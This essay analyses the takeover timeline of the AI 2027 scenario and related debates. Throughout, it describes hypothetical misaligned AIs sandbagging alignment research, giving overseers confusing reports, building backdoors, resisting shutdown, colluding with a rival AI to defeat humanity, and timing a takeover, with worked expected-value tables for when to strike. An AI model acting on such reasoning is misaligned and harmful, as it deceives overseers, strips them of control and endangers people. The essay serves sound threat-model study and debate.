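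The AIs in *AI 2027* have imperfect judgment. Agent-4 presumably expects its sabotage to go unnoticed, but researchers catch it in September 2027 because it is, in the authors' words, "not a perfectly robust schemer". Even in mid-2028, when Agent-5 is far beyond human geniuses in every field, it has only a few months of practical experience in most professions, and some humans still briefly beat it at niche skills. In the slowdown ending, the American AI Safer-3 worries about "unknown unknowns" in building its own successors and would like more time to be careful.

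An AI that recognised this kind of uncertainty would have another reason to wait, because extra power would give it a margin for error. It might aim for overwhelming superiority because it couldn't tell a 90% chance of success from a 99% chance. That would explain Consensus-1's long delay better than the idea that it was waiting to gain a last fraction of a per cent. But an AI that didn't recognise the uncertainty could attack early. If several AIs were equally strong and equally hostile, the first to attack would probably be the one that most overestimated its chances.

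## Who is in a hurry in 2027, and why would rivals make an AI strike early?

In the autumn of 2027, the humans in *AI 2027* are racing against China, while Agent-4 is trying to keep them from catching it. No AI in the race ending hurries because a rival AI might overtake it. That idea comes from the more general argument about AI takeover that an AI with competitors should attack early, even if its chances of success are poor.

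### The race with China

By August 2027, American defence officials are asking whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless". Although AI is deeply unpopular with the public, the White House believes it must keep developing it or lose catastrophically to China. It draws up plans in case the American lead is threatened. One option is to take datacenters from the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, compared with DeepCent's 10%. The Pentagon is also to plan attacks on Chinese datacenters as a last resort.

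China reaches many of the same conclusions from a weaker position. DeepCent is progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, and new American export controls on chips will probably widen the gap. Some officials in Beijing want to steal another model, and others want to act against Taiwan, which makes more than 80% of American AI chips. China is also interested in an arms control treaty, but its approaches to American diplomats fail.

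In September, the safety team asks OpenBrain to shelve Agent-4 and bring back Agent-3 to design a more transparent successor, even if it is less capable. The company's leaders are interested, but DeepCent is only two months behind. In October, the researchers take their case to the Oversight Committee. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the entire project depends on an AI that may be misaligned, so there is a serious chance of a takeover if OpenBrain keeps trusting it. Their opponents answer that a slowdown would give up the American lead unless the government could sabotage the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiate a treaty at the last minute. They consider both options extreme and unlikely. The CEO pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets extra safety training and better monitoring while work continues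 at almost full speed.

The two-month lead may have been more secure than the committee thought. At half OpenBrain's pace, DeepCent would need about four months to make the progress that OpenBrain made in two. By this rough calculation, a pause of several weeks would have shortened the lead without ending it. But nobody on the committee could know how long it would take to design a safer system, and China had already stolen one model that year.

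In November China offers the treaty that had seemed unlikely in October. The General Secretary fears that the United States could use advanced AI to bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have scared him about misalignment. Most of the American public favours negotiating, but when OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?", he nods. DeepCent is now three months behind, and a lead that was too small to risk in October has grown into a reason to carry on, so it is hard to imagine any lead that would have persuaded them to stop.

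### What Agent-4 is trying to avoid

If the humans discover that Agent-4 is misaligned, they may shut it down, retrain it or replace it. Agent-4 treats the Spec much as a profit-minded CEO treats regulations.

The AI protects itself by *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing worse than it could. It does most alignment research properly but holds back on the small part that might solve the problem or expose its scheming, and on research that would lead to its own replacement. It can't stop working altogether, because the humans would notice and train that behaviour away.

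In AI 2027, OpenBrain's models risk being replaced quickly. Agent-3 appears in March 2027, Agent-4 in September and Agent-5 in November, so a model may be the company's best system for only two months. An AI that wanted to stay in that position would have very little time to act. But Agent-4 thinks so fast that about a decade passes for its copies in two months, and OpenBrain has given them the job of designing the next model.

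Agent-4 can therefore make sure that its replacement serves it, and it can do most of this work openly because, according to Kokotajlo and Lifland, research on making Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4 looks very much like research on making Agent-5 follow the Spec. Agent-4 can also test designs that contain literal copies of itself, which gives it an advantage over human researchers. When humans ask about its work, it claims that the research is too complicated for them and gives needlessly confusing explanations, because a clear account might allow them to use its discoveries to align Agent-4 itself.

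This plan is the main reason Agent-4 stays in its datacenter. In a note, Kokotajlo and Lifland add that someone would eventually notice an escape, and that this cost seems to them to outweigh the benefits. They admit that they could be wrong, for three reasons:

- Agent-4 might find it difficult to make its successor loyal;
- OpenBrain, under pressure from the race, might respond to an escape with hasty and ineffective fixes, so being caught might not matter much;
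- copies outside the datacenter could move quickly and aggressively, since they would no longer need human approval.

American intelligence agencies fear a version of this, in which a rogue AI could escape and ally itself with a foreign adversary for protection from its makers. Hernán Cortés did something similar when he escaped from the Aztec capital and later destroyed it with the help of rival city-states.

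Agent-4's ability to wait also depends on humans leaving it in place. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down. Agent-4 acts differently in a later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), because the team thinks such an AI might plausibly not "go down without a fight". An AI that expects an imminent and permanent shutdown loses nothing by resisting, so even a small chance of success would be worth taking. The later scenario also gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only a month behind.

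### How Agent-5 uses the race

Agent-5 uses the humans' hurry to gain more autonomy. It shows the Oversight Committee polished prototypes of what it could do with that autonomy, including defence research, untraceable cyberattacks on China and a decisive victory in the arms race. The committee is jubilant. *AI 2027* says the committee is fairly easy to persuade, partly because China is only a few months behind. Agent-5 uses the same fear of China to influence the American military in 2028.

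Agent-5 could urge the committee to hurry without being worried about DeepCent itself. The more the committee fears China, the more of the economy and the armed forces it hands over to Agent-5, so Agent-5 would benefit from that fear even if the Chinese AI were no threat to it.

### The general argument for striking early

The argument that rivals should make a misaligned AI strike early goes as follows:

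1. Other AIs with different goals exist or will soon exist.
2. At least one of them may become stronger than the present AI, and would then stand in its way.
3. The present AI may not last until its own chances improve, because its developers may retrain it, replace it or shut it down.
4. So a poor chance of success now can be worth more than a good chance that may never arrive.

Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of taking over today and would have a 90% chance in a year. If it has only a 15% chance of lasting the year with its goals and opportunities intact, waiting gives it a 13.5% chance of taking over, so striking now gives it better odds. The break-even point is a 22% chance of lasting the year, which means a risk of about 12% each month of losing the opportunity. That risk is high, but an AI that expects its developers to replace it within two months may face a higher one.

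*Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, develops the argument about retraining and replacement by imagining an early AI that knows it is in training, has learned to score well and has some goal that means nothing to humans. Further training may accidentally change that goal. The developers may also apply new alignment techniques or abandon the model for a better one. The AI would regard a change to its goal as a catastrophe, even though humans would consider one meaningless goal as bad as another.

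If the AI can protect its goals before it is strong enough to attempt a takeover, training gives it no reason to hurry. Otherwise, the author expects it to weigh how fast its goals are drifting against how fast its chances of success are improving, and to choose a compromise date. It might tolerate a small drift. The author also considers events outside training, such as the failure of the whole project, and guesses that they are less likely in any given year but harder for the AI to prevent. They might therefore still limit how long it could wait to improve its odds by a last few percentage points.

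The first AI to attempt a takeover might therefore be badly prepared and below human level at many tasks, so people would have a better chance of defeating it. The author leaves open what would protect them from the next attempt.

In the comments, one reader objected that an AI weaker than the rest of the world combined has options besides striking or waiting. It could trade with people, negotiate, seek legal rights or argue publicly for its values, and its writings might keep influencing people even after its developers deleted it. The reader thought these strategies more likely than a takeover attempt, especially for AIs at or slightly above human level. The author found this sensible and conceded that takeover is much less attractive to an AI that probably wouldn't succeed.

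This objection is serious because the numbers above compare a gamble with a longer wait and leave out anything the AI could get by agreement. An AI with a 20% chance of winning might do better with a secure promise of a modest share, but that promise would be hard to get. If Agent-4 opened negotiations in September 2027, it would have to admit that its goals differ from OpenBrain's, which would give the safety team the proof they lack. It would then depend on the goodwill of people who could retrain it the same day. Bargaining becomes a better option if the law or a trusted institution can hold humans to their side of the deal, but OpenBrain has no such mechanism.

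Other commenters disagreed about how rational such an AI would be. One expected AIs to attack too early, mainly out of overconfidence, but doubted that they would have fixed goals and rebel to protect them. Another expected some systems to break out too early and others to wait too long. A third replied that an AI with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would probably be quite rational. One response was that an AI could understand the world very well and still reason badly about its own future selves, since training might never have tested that skill.

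A threat from a rival justifies an early strike only if the strike would stop the rival. In September 2027, Agent-4 would have to overcome the American government and then stop DeepCent, whose computers are in a hardened Chinese site that American cyberattacks had already failed to damage seriously. A failed attempt would probably end with Agent-4 switched off and its rival unharmed.

An AI that attacks too soon may also destroy things it needs. AI Impacts, a research group, points out that an AI takes a risk if it kills all humans before it can run its whole supply chain itself. People still run the power stations and chip factories in 2027, so an early strike that killed everyone could leave the AI without electricity or spare parts. The AI would instead have to take control of people and keep them working, which is harder to do by surprise.

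### Could surviving humans build a rival?

Humans could also be dangerous to an AI because of what they might build. At TED in 2023, the host asked Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment research, why an AI without envy or anger would want to destroy humanity. He replied that it might kill people as a side effect of using more and more material, or because it was using up Earth's chemical energy. He also suggested it might do so because "it doesn't want us making other super intelligences to compete with it".

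On this view, humans threaten the AI even if they can't fight it themselves, because they have already built one superintelligence and could build another with different goals. The danger would be greatest soon after the first one appeared, when other companies had nearly caught up. This gives the AI a reason to act quickly, even against people who have done nothing to it.

But the AI would only need to stop people from building a rival, and killing everyone is one of several ways to do that. Training a superintelligence takes many advanced chips, a lot of electricity and skilled researchers. An AI that controlled the chips, or the governments that regulate them, could prevent a new project and leave most people alone. Yudkowsky's point is therefore a better argument for taking control early than for killing people early.

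Yudkowsky doesn't always rely on it, either. In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A*, the podcast host Ryan Sean Adams asked him why an AI couldn't leave Earth and ignore humanity. Yudkowsky answered that it could if it wanted to, but that consuming the easily available energy on the Earth's surface would let it "colonize the universe slightly earlier". He didn't mention rivals. Agent-5 gives up this same small head start when it decides against a coup. The head start can be reason enough to kill people if the AI doesn't care about them and risks nothing by it, but it is a poor reason to attack while they could still win.

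### The AI's own reasons for urgency

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 fears exposure, shutdown and replacement by a model with other goals, so it sandbags, writes confusing reports and works on a successor loyal to itself. The scenario does not show it worrying that DeepCent will build a stronger AI first. Agent-4 slows some of OpenBrain's research to avoid being replaced, which would be a strange choice if its main concern were staying ahead of China.

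Agent-5 has the broader task of removing threats to Agent-4. These would presumably include a Chinese superintelligence and humans who might build another AI, but neither threat gives Agent-5 a deadline in the story. In November 2027, its first priority is to work out how to make the next model loyal to Agent-5 without the humans noticing, and it has succeeded by the time OpenBrain deploys Agent-5. Its next priority is to gain more autonomy and influence, which it does at a pace the humans will accept. Even when Consensus-1 kills people in 2030, *AI 2027* doesn't mention that they might have built another AI.

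## Is the long wait consistent with the earlier urgency?

The long wait is mostly consistent with the AI's urgency in 2027, because a misaligned AI has strong reasons to take control quickly and much weaker ones to kill people quickly. The exception is the period from early 2028 until Consensus-1 replaces the two superintelligences in 2029. DeepCent-2 is still a danger to Agent-5 during that time, and AI 2027 doesn't explain why an AI so concerned with reliability lets the danger last so long.

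### The charge of inconsistency

In 2027, a lead of two or three months over China seems to decide who will control the future. OpenBrain fears losing that lead, so it keeps using an AI that its own researchers suspect. If a rival a few months behind is so dangerous, an AI that wants to win should act before the rival catches up. But no AI in the race ending attacks until mid-2030, a wait of 30 months, which is ten times DeepCent's lag in November 2027. Either the rival was less dangerous than everyone thought, or the AI is taking a reckless gamble by waiting.

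Critics have come close to making this charge. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reposts on the forum LessWrong a critique by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Nobody in the 53 comments there asks why an AI with a dangerous rival would wait, and readers of Alexander's blog don't appear to have asked either.

In *50*, an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Filan (2026) asked Lifland why the takeover needs another two years if the AI is so good at everything. Until the end of 2027, the speed of events depends on AI getting smarter, which happens extremely quickly. Filan reasoned that some slower process must then determine when the AI is willing to strike, perhaps the time it takes to build things.

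Lifland agreed that this was the basic logic, with an intelligence explosion in 2027 and an industrial explosion in 2028 and 2029. He also conceded that the AI might have "a bit of a weird combination" of beliefs, since it is very confident that humans won't take back control but not yet confident that it could survive without them. He didn't think the team had thought much about the exact timing.

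Those two beliefs are compatible, since an AI could have every government on its side and still depend on human workers to make its chips. But slow construction explains only why the AI would like more time, not how Agent-5 could safely take that time while DeepCent-2 was still around.

### What the AI has to do quickly

Most of the urgency in 2027 comes from humans. If the AI never shared the Oversight Committee's fear of China, its later patience doesn't contradict that urgency. This answers the simplest version of the objection, but DeepCent-2 could still wreck Agent-5's plans, whether or not any AI worried about it in 2027.

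Lifland's account of why Agent-4 stays in its datacenter also suggests that the AI does care about keeping ahead. He told Filan that an escaped AI probably couldn't get enough computing power to keep up with the AIs inside the companies, because those companies control most of the world's AI chips. On this account, Agent-4 stays because OpenBrain's chips, and later the government's trust, give it the best chance of keeping ahead.

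The AI needs to gain control quickly over computing power, the design of the next model and the people who make decisions, and it does. Agent-5 is loyal to Agent-4 by November 2027 and has complete control of OpenBrain's computing power by mid-2028. Killing people would add little to this control. Lifland placed the point of no return at the end of 2027 and said that afterwards the AIs are "not in a rush".

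Rivalry may even give each AI a reason to keep the people in its own country alive for as long as it might have to fight the other. If Agent-5 killed the American population in 2028, it would lose the workers building its factories, while DeepCent-2 would still have one of the largest workforces in the world.

The distinction between taking control and killing people explains the last part of the wait well, but it explains the delay in 2028 less well, because Agent-5's control isn't secure while another superintelligence has an army.

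### The hazard before and after the merger

The third section's model of waiting can account for this change in danger. In that model, an AI should wait as long as the yearly percentage growth in its chance of success exceeds the yearly hazard.

Suppose the hazard is 20% a year while DeepCent-2 is a separate power and 1% a year after the merger. *AI 2027* gives only the year of the merger, 2029, so this estimate assumes mid-2029. (Lifland, recalling the story from memory, placed it in 2028, which would shorten the dangerous period.) The AI then has a 74% chance of keeping its opportunity through the first 18 months and, if it does, a 99% chance of keeping it through the last 12. If a strike in mid-2030 has a 99% chance of working, the plan succeeds about 73% of the time.

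On these invented numbers, one month before the merger is more dangerous than the whole year after it. But in 2029 Consensus-1 only has to compare striking now with striking later, so the danger Agent-5 faced in 2028 is irrelevant to its decision. Consensus-1's own hazard is low, but if it had stayed at 20%, waiting another year would have carried an 18% chance of losing everything, and Consensus-1 should have struck almost at once.

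The merger also means Agent-5 has to share what it wins, which the loss of distant galaxies doesn't account for. The next table shows how high the risk before the merger could be with Agent-5 still preferring the full wait to a coup in December 2027. It still assumes the 1% hazard after the merger and the 99% chance of success in 2030. An early coup counts as a success only if it defeats both DeepCent-2 and humans.

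| Chance that a coup in December 2027 gives Agent-5 everything | Highest yearly hazard before the merger if Agent-5 keeps the whole prize | Highest yearly hazard if it keeps 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 79% | 55% |
| 0.50 | 45% | 21% |
| 0.60 | 33% | 9% |
| 0.80 | 14% | None: the coup is always better |

Agent-5's patience makes sense only if it was weak in December 2027. If an early coup had only a 30% chance of beating everyone, waiting could be worth a very large risk during 2028. But if the chance was 80%, no deal that gave away 30% of the prize would be worth waiting for. The story suggests Agent-5 was weak, since humans could probably still switch it off in December and DeepCent was about three months behind.

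The table assumes that goals compete for resources, so a share for DeepCent-2 is a loss for Agent-5. The loss would be smaller if the two AIs wanted similar things. The goals of both AIs' designers seem to involve research, and the Chinese AI's goals are also represented in the final "utopia". *AI 2027* leaves out the details because, according to a note, they didn't seem important.

### Why Agent-5 bargains in 2028

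Agent-5 seems to have a growing lead over DeepCent-2. In early 2028 DeepCent-2 is only mildly superhuman, while Agent-5 was already a superintelligence in December 2027 and is far beyond human geniuses by mid-2028. If DeepCent is still progressing at half OpenBrain's pace, it won't overtake Agent-5, so Agent-5 has no need to attack early to prevent that. DeepCent-2 has more reason to hurry because it is the one falling behind, and it might decide to fight, or to tell its government everything, before its position gets worse.

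That makes it dangerous for Agent-5 to just keep growing. It also can't rely on a quick victory. *AI 2027* lists weapons that Agent-5 might develop for the American military, including undersea drones that track enemy nuclear submarines and small explosive drones that spies could launch at datacenters from a few kilometres away. With enough of these weapons, Agent-5 might disable China's nuclear forces and DeepCent-2 in one attack. But Agent-5 doesn't have them in early 2028, and the Chinese AIs start a similar buildup at the same time.

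A bargain can leave both AIs better off because a war between them could help humans. Suppose a war would give Agent-5 a 60% chance of winning everything and DeepCent-2 a 20% chance, with a 20% chance that humans would realise what was happening and shut both down. Suppose that if the AIs cooperate instead, they defeat humanity 95% of the time and divide the results 70 to 30. Agent-5's expected share is then 66.5% and DeepCent-2's is 28.5%, so both do better than by fighting.

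This is a good explanation of why Agent-5 bargains, but not of why the merger takes so long. At a hazard of 20% a year, bringing the merger forward by nine months, from mid-2029 to autumn 2028, would raise the chance of reaching it safely from 74% to 86%. Consensus-1 later waits for a much smaller improvement.

The delay may be partly because the governments have to agree to the merger, and their fear of each other's weapons makes them want a settlement. It may also be because both countries have to replace their chips, which takes time even for superintelligences. AI 2027 includes the arms buildup and the chip replacement but doesn't give either as a reason for the delay. It says only that the agreement follows "much AI-assisted debate".

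The arms race adds a danger, because Agent-5 warns the American military of an AI-assisted nuclear first strike. A frightened president or general might act on that warning, and a nuclear war could destroy both AIs' datacenters. The AIs may control the information that reaches commanders well enough to prevent this, but it's an odd risk for Agent-5 to take so soon after rejecting a coup as less reliable. The best defence of the plan is that the arms race gives Agent-5 special economic zones, factories and a place in the armed forces, which it might not have got in peacetime.

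### How the shared successor protects both AIs

Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 can't rely on a promise, because the stronger one could break it later. In *AI 2027*, they instead build a new AI whose goals are the terms of their deal. Humans can't do this today, but *AI 2027* predicts it will be easy for anyone who has solved alignment for superintelligence, since someone who can make an AI follow a company's specification can also make it follow a treaty. The new AI could pursue a compromise between the two AIs' interests or always obey an agreed set of rules.

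Then each side replaces its old systems while the other watches. Lifland told Filan that the new chips can run only AIs with the agreed goals, so neither side can secretly switch its old AI back on.

One side could still break the deal partway through. In the authors' example, it defects when the replacement is 30% complete, and the converted part of its own infrastructure fights against it. Suppose each side starts with 100 units of strength, or that the defector starts with 200 against 100, and that both convert at the same rate:

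| Share replaced when one side defects | Equal sides: defector against everyone else | Defector twice as strong: defector against everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 against 100 | 200 against 100 |
| 10% | 90 against 110 | 180 against 120 |
| 30% | 70 against 130 | 140 against 160 |
| 60% | 40 against 160 | 80 against 220 |

At 30%, a defector as strong as its rival would face a combined force almost twice its own strength. Its position gets worse with every further chip, so if it was ever going to break the deal, it should have done so at the start.

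In ordinary disarmament, if two countries have 100 weapons each and both promise to scrap 30%, but one secretly keeps them all, the honest one is left with 70 against 100. In the exchange, by contrast, the honest side loses nothing because its converted machines still fight against a defector, so on this argument neither side needs to trust the other.

The procedure gives less protection when the sides are unequal. In the last column, the stronger side has the advantage until a quarter of the replacement is complete. But its advantage was bigger before the exchange began, so the treaty doesn't create the temptation to attack. DeepCent-2 would be at greatest risk at the beginning, but it already faced that risk without a treaty.

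A hidden flaw in the successor would be harder to guard against. Watching the other side install its chips doesn't prove the new AI will do what both sides agreed, so DeepCent-2 would have to check a design that a smarter AI had helped to write. Agent-5 is very good at this kind of deception and has already built backdoors into the copies of itself that OpenBrain specially trained to keep government secrets, so they can pass useful information to the rest of the collective.

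DeepCent-2 might risk being cheated anyway. In the war example, it can expect 28.5% of the prize from cooperating and 20% from fighting, so the deal is still better for it if the chance of being cheated out of everything is below about 30%. The treaty probably makes bargaining safer than war for both AIs, provided that DeepCent-2 is clever enough to find most tricks.

### Would a defender six months behind be too late?

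Another problem for the story is that if the AI needs years to prepare its attack, other AIs could use those years to prepare a defence. In his comments on Buterin's critique, Kokotajlo agreed that a friendly rival AI and its company could counter any particular method of attack in time. But he expected power to be too concentrated by then, and he thought six months was "probably too big of a lead" for the defenders to overcome. The stronger AI might think of a strategy they had missed, or sabotage their preparations.

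Tom Davidson, who had built an earlier model of how quickly AI might take off, replied that a six-month delay seems fine if physical infrastructure and takeover take several years. He concluded that people should be much happier about a future in which only one company manages to align its AI, and that they have a reason to oppose merging all the companies into one project.

At the end of 2028 in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead would matter much less in industry than in thinking. The robot economy then doubles in somewhat less than a year. If two robot economies started with the same resources and doubled every year, the one with a six-month lead would be about 1.4 times the size of the other. If they doubled every six months, it would be twice the size. A gap of that size would put the defender at a serious but not hopeless disadvantage. Six months at Agent-5's speed, however, amounts to a century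 of thinking. If the economy's doubling time fell to one month, which *AI 2027* describes as possible later on, a six-month lead would produce a 64-fold difference in industry too.

Davidson is right about the stage in which both sides are building factories. Kokotajlo mainly worries about an earlier stage, in which the leading AI wins over the government before it has many robots. Within a few months of December 2027, Agent-5 is a trusted adviser to most senior American officials. A company six months behind would then have something like Agent-4. If that AI were honest, it might help researchers expose Agent-5, but it would have to persuade people who already talk to Agent-5 for hours a day.

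Kokotajlo was more hopeful about a race in which several American companies stayed within three months of the leader. Even then, at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, and he expected the extra work of aligning an AI to delay a company by more than three months, so a company that did this work would fall behind.

Davidson's objection is strongest against the idea that a lead in AI research is decisive by itself. A six-month lead is decisive only if the leader uses it to stop the others, and Agent-5 has to do this during 2028, while it is still building the means to win.

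### Could one of the AIs side with humans?

A second superintelligence would be a poor defender if it were also misaligned. Lukas Finnveden, who has written about making deals with AIs, replied to Davidson that several misaligned superintelligences would probably be willing and able to work together to overthrow humanity and "divide the spoils". Abram Demski, another commenter, doubted that more companies would help much, because they would all train their AIs with similar methods on similar data. He added that data from one AI can already make another behave like it.

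Davidson asked why the AIs would collude with each other rather than with some group of humans. If just one of them teamed up with people, it could inform on all the others. A commenter, GideonF, described one of three misaligned AIs offering to use humanity's resources to defeat the other two, in return for 80% of everything it could ever reach. An equal split among the three AIs would give it only 33%.

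Davidson thought humans might be better placed to make such deals. They can use courts and contracts that they mean to uphold, while an AI that plans to break the law and lie to gain power gives other AIs little reason to believe its promises. He compared this to revolutions, where the winners often turn on each other once they have destroyed the rule of law. An AI that values each extra resource less than the last might also accept a small amount of resources, which a few people could offer without everyone else's agreement.

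Thane Ruthenis thought such deals were impossible because humans couldn't enforce a bargain with a superintelligence. In Ruthenis's view, it would betray humans when they stopped being useful, and if they asked it for tools to check that it would keep its word, it would tamper with the tools.

Finnveden favoured offering deals to AIs but didn't think they would reliably prevent a takeover. He thought it less than 50% likely that humans would promise AIs a large part of all future resources, even if doing so could save humanity. The AIs wouldn't have to rely on each other's promises, because they could arrange for each to keep some bargaining power after the takeover. The shared successor in *AI 2027* is one way to do that.

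The two also disagreed about whether humans would know which AI to believe. Finnveden expected arguments between very advanced AIs to become too hard for people to judge, because the AIs would have information people couldn't check and could build arguments with flaws people couldn't find. Davidson thought some evidence might be simple, such as proof that an AI had tried to copy itself out of its datacenter or had withheld an answer it knew. He accepted that a clever AI would choose plans that were hard to explain to people, but said this would limit what it could do. He also conceded that superintelligent AIs would eventually become good enough at making deals, but that humans might not.

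Lifland told Filan in 2026 that misaligned AIs from different companies could "probably" cooperate, but that it was unclear and depended on how similar their goals were.

This debate matters most for 2028, when DeepCent-2 is the only party that understands Agent-5. DeepCent-2 could warn the General Secretary, who was already frightened of misalignment in November 2027. But a convincing warning would show that an AI can deceive the people who test it, which might lead him to shut down DeepCent-2 as well. DeepCent-2 would have to persuade him that only the American AI was a traitor. It can get a guaranteed share from Agent-5 without that risk, so collusion seems more likely, though hardly certain.

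Agent-5 can't rule out a betrayal while DeepCent-2 exists separately, which is another reason to give 2028 a high hazard. The merger removes that danger because it leaves no other superintelligence to make humanity an offer.

### New rivals during the wait

A long wait also gives people time to build other AIs. Smaller companies could make their own, and someone could release an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. One reader asked Kokotajlo how a rogue AI could be so frightening in 2027 when equally capable AIs, which might be freely available a year later, didn't deserve a mention in 2028. This may be the closest any reader came to the charge of inconsistency, although the question was about open models, not the AI's decision to wait.

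Kokotajlo answered that a small laboratory might release the equivalent of a February 2027 model in 2028, but that by then large numbers of superintelligences would be working in the economy and the armed forces. With access to American intelligence data, they would probably discover any terrorist group that used the model to build a biological weapon. If someone released a dangerous organism, the superintelligences would know how to stop it or limit the damage. He said he wasn't confident about this and that the team had thought about it only a little.

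His answer covers people who misuse a model, but not a model that becomes a rival. Lifland's argument about escaped AIs partly addresses that second case. A downloaded model would need a huge number of chips to catch up with Consensus-1, and the leading companies have most of the chips. An AI that was dangerous when it was the best in the world may be much less dangerous when it is a year out of date.

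Competing companies are a bigger threat, because they have their own chips. Kokotajlo imagined the leading AIs and their companies spending 2028 trying to "gobble up, partner with, or squash their competitors". OpenBrain could drive rivals out of business with better products, or Agent-5 could arrange a merger through political manoeuvring. He expected that if a minor company or some academics did find out how to align a human-level AI, they would be too late. Agent-5 might also hold them back with regulation and distractions.

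He called this his "headcanon", a word fans use for something they believe about a story that isn't in it. *AI 2027* doesn't describe what happens to the trailing American companies in the race ending. In the slowdown ending, the President uses a law on defence production to close the AI projects of the five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The companies accept this because their leaders get a place in the new organisation. Kokotajlo supposes that a similar merger happens in the race ending. This is plausible, but an important part of the wait depends on it and nothing in the text supports it.

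Lifland also commented on LessWrong that building an aligned AI may matter less than finding a way to tell whether an existing AI is aligned. The AIs would have to keep humans from discovering the methods they use to check each other. He thought superintelligences could probably do this, but that AIs only somewhat above human level might have serious difficulty. A small laboratory without the chips to compete with Agent-5 could still discover such a method.

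The AI would find it much harder to wait in a closer race. Lifland told Filan that the team decided to write about a single dominant company in early 2024, when OpenAI was probably ahead, and that he now thinks a close race is more likely. The later scenario from the AI Futures Project begins with four competitors. If each of three other AIs independently had a 10% chance per year of revealing the conspiracy to humans, the chance that at least one would do so in a given year would be 27%. But Lifland also expects a small lead to grow as AI gets more capable. A company two months ahead during very rapid progress would have far better AIs, and it might be able to buy chips from competitors who would use them less productively.

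Some rivals may not exist yet when the AI has to decide. Filan described an argument by an earlier guest, Guive Assadi, that AIs with different goals would keep human property rights for their own protection. If they killed humans and took their property, a later, better AI could do the same to them. By this argument, the prospect of new rivals would be a reason never to strike. Lifland doubted that AIs would keep expecting stronger successors, because there are limits to intelligence. Consensus-1 has less to fear from future rivals than most AIs would, since no other AI in the story is in a position to build one.

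## Could people use the waiting years to defend themselves?

People could use the wait to defend themselves if they had a trustworthy AI nearly as capable as the one threatening them. In AI 2027's race ending they have no such AI, so most of their defences would have to come from the AIs that end up killing them. Vitalik Buterin, in a critique that Kokotajlo reposted on LessWrong in July 2025, objects that the leading AI in the story gains enormous economic and destructive power while everyone else's economy and defences stay roughly where they were.

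### Buterin's case for defence

Buterin points out that the scenario's own infographic has cures for cancer and ageing, as well as mind uploading, by 2029, and nanobots as an emerging technology by 2030. He finds it implausible that nobody in such a world would have a wearable device that makes and injects treatments for new infections on the spot. He accepts that many of his proposals would be unrealistic on a short timeline in the world of 2025. But he argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

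His first line of defence is public health. Better ventilation, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light might cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected might cut it another threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system another 1.5-fold. Together these make an 18-fold cut, and he puts the total at perhaps 10 to 20-fold. He says this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles. The usual textbook figure is that one person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity. A tenfold cut would still leave each case causing more than one other, so his claim about measles needs the upper end of his range.

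Slower transmission wouldn't protect the people an attacker infects directly. But Buterin also wants equipment that constantly sequences genetic material in the environment and flags unknown viruses. This would make it much harder for weapons to infect almost everyone before anybody notices, as they do in *AI 2027*.

Buterin acknowledges that he is more optimistic about computer security than most experts. He expects attackers to have the advantage only while they alone have an AI that finds bugs. Once everyone has one, developers can find the bugs before release, or prove mathematically that a critical program has none. Part of his evidence is a decline in bugs per thousand lines of code, which he took from a survey by an AI research tool. He argues more convincingly that if the story's hundred million copies of a superintelligent AI can't write secure code for the systems that keep people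 alive, superintelligence must be much weaker than AI 2027 assumes.

The last defence is against persuasion. Buterin wants a more fragmented internet and AIs that run on people's own devices and are loyal to them. A Taiwanese app that checks messages on the user's phone is an early example. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have the help of a "slightly less Wildly Superintelligent analyzer". Giving one to everybody would take too long, but the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make most of the decisions that matter in the story could have one sooner.

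For all this to save more than a few hobbyists, Buterin sets three preconditions:

- local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and Consensus-1 doesn't control them all;
- Consensus-1 can't hack everyone else's defences and switch them off at once;
- Consensus-1 doesn't control information so completely that nobody wants to build defences.

He thinks the first could go either way, depending on whether governments hand their security to one big supplier or combine local and open-source technology. Pessimists usually treat the other two as lost causes, but his sections on hacking and persuasion argue that they aren't.

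### Partial failure as a deterrent

Buterin thinks a biological war against an AI would be extremely dangerous however well people prepared. But an AI that is already powerful has a lot to lose, so it might not attack if there were a high chance of even partial failure. In 2029, Consensus-1 has factories all over the world and most people trust it, but a botched attack would quickly destroy that trust.

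The strength of this deterrent depends on what happens after the botched attack. Kokotajlo agreed that real events would probably be much messier than the story, which he and his co-authors had been under pressure to keep short and simple. He could imagine a war instead of a single biological strike. He still thought humanity's situation would be grim, because by then the AI would be the better strategist and in a stronger position.

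The next table uses invented probabilities for the two stages to show the AI's total chance of taking over, either through the strike alone or by winning a war afterwards.

| Chance that the strike works outright | AI wins 90% of wars that follow | AI wins 50% | AI wins 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 95% | 91% |
| 50% | 95% | 75% | 55% |
| 10% | 91% | 55% | 19% |

Filters and early warning would move the AI down the table by making a clean strike less likely. But if it would win nine out of ten wars even without a clean strike, cutting the chance of one from 90% to 10% lowers its overall chance of winning by only eight percentage points. A reckless AI would attack regardless. Consensus-1 is unusually cautious, though, and in 2029 it puts off its strike for a much smaller improvement than that. Buterin's deterrent would probably work on it for a while, but it would use the time to find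 a way round the defences. To deter it permanently, people would have to keep improving the defences as fast as it improved its means of attack.

People would also have to be able to fight. Kokotajlo accepted that Buterin's three preconditions might prevent a sudden, total victory for the AI, but he didn't think they would keep it from winning the war. Even if France had a power grid that a superintelligence couldn't hack, he wrote, France would still have to defeat a huge army of robots and drones from the world's two largest economies.

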